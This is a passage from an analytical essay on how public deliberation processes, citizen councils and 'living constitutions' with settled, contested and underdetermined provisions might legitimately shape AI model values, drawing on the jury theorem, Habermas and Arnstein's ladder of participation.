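Each voter is still right 60% of the time on average, but now the other 14 add almost nothing to the majority's accuracy. With a thousand voters, the majority would nearly always follow the story, so it would be right only half the time. This is a difficulty for Klingefjord and colleagues, who want values to get wiser as more people take part.

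Giving each voter a different story about the same pair would help, because one bad story would then mislead one voter instead of all 15. It would help more if several people and several models wrote the stories.

Discussion makes people's mistakes less independent, so participants in a deliberative poll can't be treated as independent voters. Its defenders have to argue that discussion makes people right often enough to make up for the mistakes they now share. That is plausible when someone in the group knows something the others don't, but less so when a confident speaker is wrong.

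### When agreement is supposed to make a norm valid

Habermas rejected the comparison between moral questions and a jury's question about who committed a crime. In *Truth and Justification*, he held that a factual statement can be true even if nobody would ever agree to it, but that a moral norm is right if it deserves everyone's agreement under good enough conditions. In this view, reaching agreement in the right way makes the norm valid, rather than revealing a separate moral fact.

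Habermas's conditions are quite different from those of the jury theorem, which needs voters who don't copy each other's mistakes. He wanted people to influence each other as much as possible, provided they did it with reasons. He also needed everyone affected to be included, so that, in the words Tessler and colleagues quote, "no one capable of making a relevant contribution has been excluded". A random sample is enough for the jury theorem but not for this requirement. The trial recruited only adults, so it excluded the teenager who asks the question, who is the person most affected.

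The trial satisfies neither theory. The voters are all influenced by the same story, which weakens their agreement as evidence. They also can't reply to the story, so their agreement lacks the kind of authority that Habermas thought discussion could give. Taylor's account of moral learning requires neither independent voters nor discussion, because a person who corrects a mistake has gained something even if no one else agrees, and a vote can at most record that gain.

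The Institute could reply that Habermas set this test for norms, not values. He thought values express what is good for a particular person or community, and different communities may reasonably rank them differently. On this view, nobody has to agree with the woman whose card says to help people adhere to their religion. But "the model should follow this card with every user who asks about abortion" is a norm, and it affects people who hold other values. Participants would need to discuss that norm directly, including what it would mean for users who don't share the value on the card.

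### Fair input and good results

People who disagree about the nature of moral truth can still ask whether a process is legitimate. Political scientists often distinguish input legitimacy, which depends on whether the organisers consulted the right people and counted their answers fairly, from output legitimacy, which depends on whether the results are good compared with those of other processes.

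The fairness of a process does not determine the quality of its result. A fair vote could choose a reply that makes a frightened girl more afraid, while an experienced counsellor at the company could write one that helps her without consulting anybody.

Klingefjord and colleagues use this distinction and count the 89% of participants who thought their card had a fair position as evidence of output legitimacy. By their own definitions, this is better evidence of input legitimacy, because it concerns how the process counted people's answers. They acknowledge that they didn't ask whether people thought the right group had been consulted, and that full output legitimacy would depend on what the public thinks of a model that follows the graph. The trial therefore provides some evidence that the process counted answers fairly, but very little about whether its results are good.

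Outsiders, such as women who have faced the girl's decision, religious counsellors and doctors, could test the results by comparing replies without knowing how each was produced. If they preferred the developer's usual reply to one based on the winning card, the developer would have to decide how much weight to give a fair process that produces worse advice.

### Who set the questions, and who can refuse the answer?

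The organisers made important decisions before anyone took part. The Institute chose three prompts, and Meta chose the four countries for its forum, all of which have many Meta users. The forum's results fall under 12 questions about how chatbots should behave, and none is about who should decide this. Participants could say whether a chatbot should flirt with its users, but none of the proposals was about whether Meta should have the final say.

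No organiser can avoid this completely, because somebody has to write the first question before there is a public body to approve it. But participants could reserve part of the session for their own questions. OpenAI could have asked people which topics its 2025 study should have included, then used their answers to choose the prompts for the next study.

Who takes part also matters. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that people were less willing to join a discussion run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics avoid an interview with a chatbot, the results will underrepresent the users most likely to want a model that says less and refers people elsewhere.

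A minority's view can also get lost when a process combines the results of separate groups. To include more people, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements. If a tenth of the residents share an unpopular view and one of them sits at each table, each is outnumbered nine to one. Later rounds would then start from statements that may barely mention their view. Seating some of them together at the start would give them at least a few tables where they could develop their case.

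The hardest question is who can refuse the result. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on urban programmes, ranked forms of public participation by how much power they give citizens, using a ladder of eight rungs in three groups.

| Group | Rungs, from the lowest | An example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonparticipation | Manipulation, therapy | A company surveys people to advertise a decision it has already made |
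| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | A company asks for opinions and decides which to follow |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | A company must follow a public body's decision, or needs its consent |

OpenAI's 2025 study was a consultation, because the company decided which proposals to adopt. OpenAI says its internal review weighed people's preferences alongside its safety policy, the practical limits of deployment, and product changes already under way. Participants had no comparable right to reject OpenAI's interpretation of their answers.

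A developer has good reasons to keep some power to refuse proposals, including OpenAI's concern about mass political persuasion. The participants also weren't elected, and the public can't remove them if their advice turns out badly. But a product change that is already under way is a much weaker reason to refuse a proposal than a safety risk. A company could publish its reason for each refusal and let the participants respond before finalizing it. The company would still make the final decision, but outsiders could judge whether it was using that power well.

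The American trial doesn't fit neatly on the ladder, because no developer had promised to do anything with the result. There is still an uncomfortable comparison with "therapy", one of the lower rungs. Arnstein used the term for exercises in which officials invite people to take part but then treat their attitudes as the problem. Her examples included housing authorities that used tenants' groups to promote campaigns about controlling one's children. An interview that starts from a political demand and continues until the participant says something more personal could work similarly. The difference is that participants can edit their cards before approving them.

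### Keeping the disagreement in the document

A Danish proposal would leave disagreements in a constitution instead of removing them. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, have in mind a national model that a public programme builds for Denmark. Citizens would propose and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide on them. Each provision would get one of three labels:

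- **Settled:** The committee has reached a conclusion without serious objection.
- **Contested:** People still disagree in good faith after an informed discussion. The document gives a main version and at least one minority version, and says who supports each and why.
- **Underdetermined:** The constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because the law differs between countries where people use the model.

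A disagreement counts as contested only if it comes from a recognisable group rather than a few individuals, and is about values rather than facts. Whoever wants the label must show that it applies. The same committee writes both versions, because a separate author might draft the minority's text badly.

For the girl's question, under the main version, the model might help her make her own decision. Under a minority version, with religious supporters named beside it, the model might help a user follow her faith's teaching if she has asked for that. This would record the condition that the woman in the published interview insisted on but that was missing from her card. It would also let auditors notice if one group's position was the minority version year after year.

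Beltoft and colleagues leave it to whoever trains and deploys a model to decide how it should act on the labels. They suggest that it could present the range of positions, use the main version unless someone has chosen another, or hand the matter to a person. Their proposal also treats commitments based on human rights as settled from the start. That works for a ban on torture, but in the abortion dispute one side appeals to a right to life and the other to a right to decide. Anyone who can declare one of these the settled human right can decide the dispute before the committee meets.

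The researchers tested how well the procedure resists sabotage by simulating 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Some citizens were attackers who tried to get harmful provisions adopted or to flood the committee with false claims of disagreement. A run passed if at least 90% of the provisions adopted were harmless. With half of the committee's seats reserved for developers, at least 95% of runs passed as long as attackers pushing harmful provisions made up no more than 55% of citizens. That limit rose to 80% when attackers only flooded the committee.

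The process's resistance to attack depends heavily on the assumption that all the developers are honest, because their votes help block a harmful provision until attackers hold too many of the citizens' seats. Honest members vote correctly on harm 85% of the time, and attackers vote for a harmful provision 95% of the time. If half of the citizens are attackers, a harmful provision gets about 18 of the 25 votes it needs, 12 from attackers and six from honest members who make a mistake. If all the citizens are attackers, it gets about 28 votes, 24 from attackers and four by mistake, and passes.

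| Share of seats held by developers | Typical share of harmless provisions when at least 75% of citizens are attackers |
|---|---|
| 0% or 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 75% or 100% | 100% |

Beltoft and colleagues point out that a large majority of developers makes the committee safer but gives citizens less power. It also requires the public to trust developers, whose unchecked power was one reason for involving the public. A more informative simulation would make some developers attackers too, or have them favour provisions that suit their employer.

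Like the jury theorem, the simulation also assumes that voters are usually right. Every provision is either harmful or harmless, and honest members recognise which 85% of the time. This is a reasonable way to model sabotage, but in a dispute about abortion, honest people disagree about which provision is harmful, and no simulation can determine which one is.

Even with no attackers, an average of 465 items were still waiting for review at the end of a run, and only 77% of harmless proposals had made it into the constitution. The committee could review only 20 items per round, but new proposals alone averaged 20 per round, and it also had to deal with claims of disagreement. A real committee would need more time or a way to combine similar proposals, and whoever combined them would gain some of the influence that GPT-4 had when it merged cards.

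### A council that chooses but doesn't draft

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, June 2026) proposes giving Americans more definite power over a narrower decision. A council of 100 randomly chosen people would spend three months learning about AI, then select three constitutions for AI models. Developers, research organisations and members of the public could submit candidates, though a public submission would need 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would test how models trained on each candidate behave.

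A developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three. The council would therefore have more power than OpenAI's participants had, because a company that ignored it would lose the contracts. That is still well short of citizen control, since a company that earns enough elsewhere could give up the contracts and carry on as before.

Choosing between complete documents would solve a problem with voting on separate principles, because members could see what a constitution leaves out and how its parts fit together. The documents could differ substantially. As the Harvard Gazette reports, Microsoft published a code of conduct in September 2026 that rejects legal personhood for AI, while Anthropic's constitution expresses deep uncertainty about Claude's moral status. A council could hear the arguments and choose either document or both.

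But people who can't draft can only choose from what others have written. If every candidate tells the model to stay neutral about abortion, a council that would prefer something else can't get it. Frazier would let later councils amend the constitutions they inherit, but that would help only after two years. The first council could do better if it could send a candidate back to its drafters with a list of objections.

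Much would also depend on how the council votes. If each member has three votes and the top three candidates win, 51 members who vote together could choose all three constitutions. If each member has only one vote, any 26 members who agree can guarantee their choice a place among the three, because at most two other candidates could get as many votes. That group still might not get a model that uses its choice, because the developers would decide which of the three to use.
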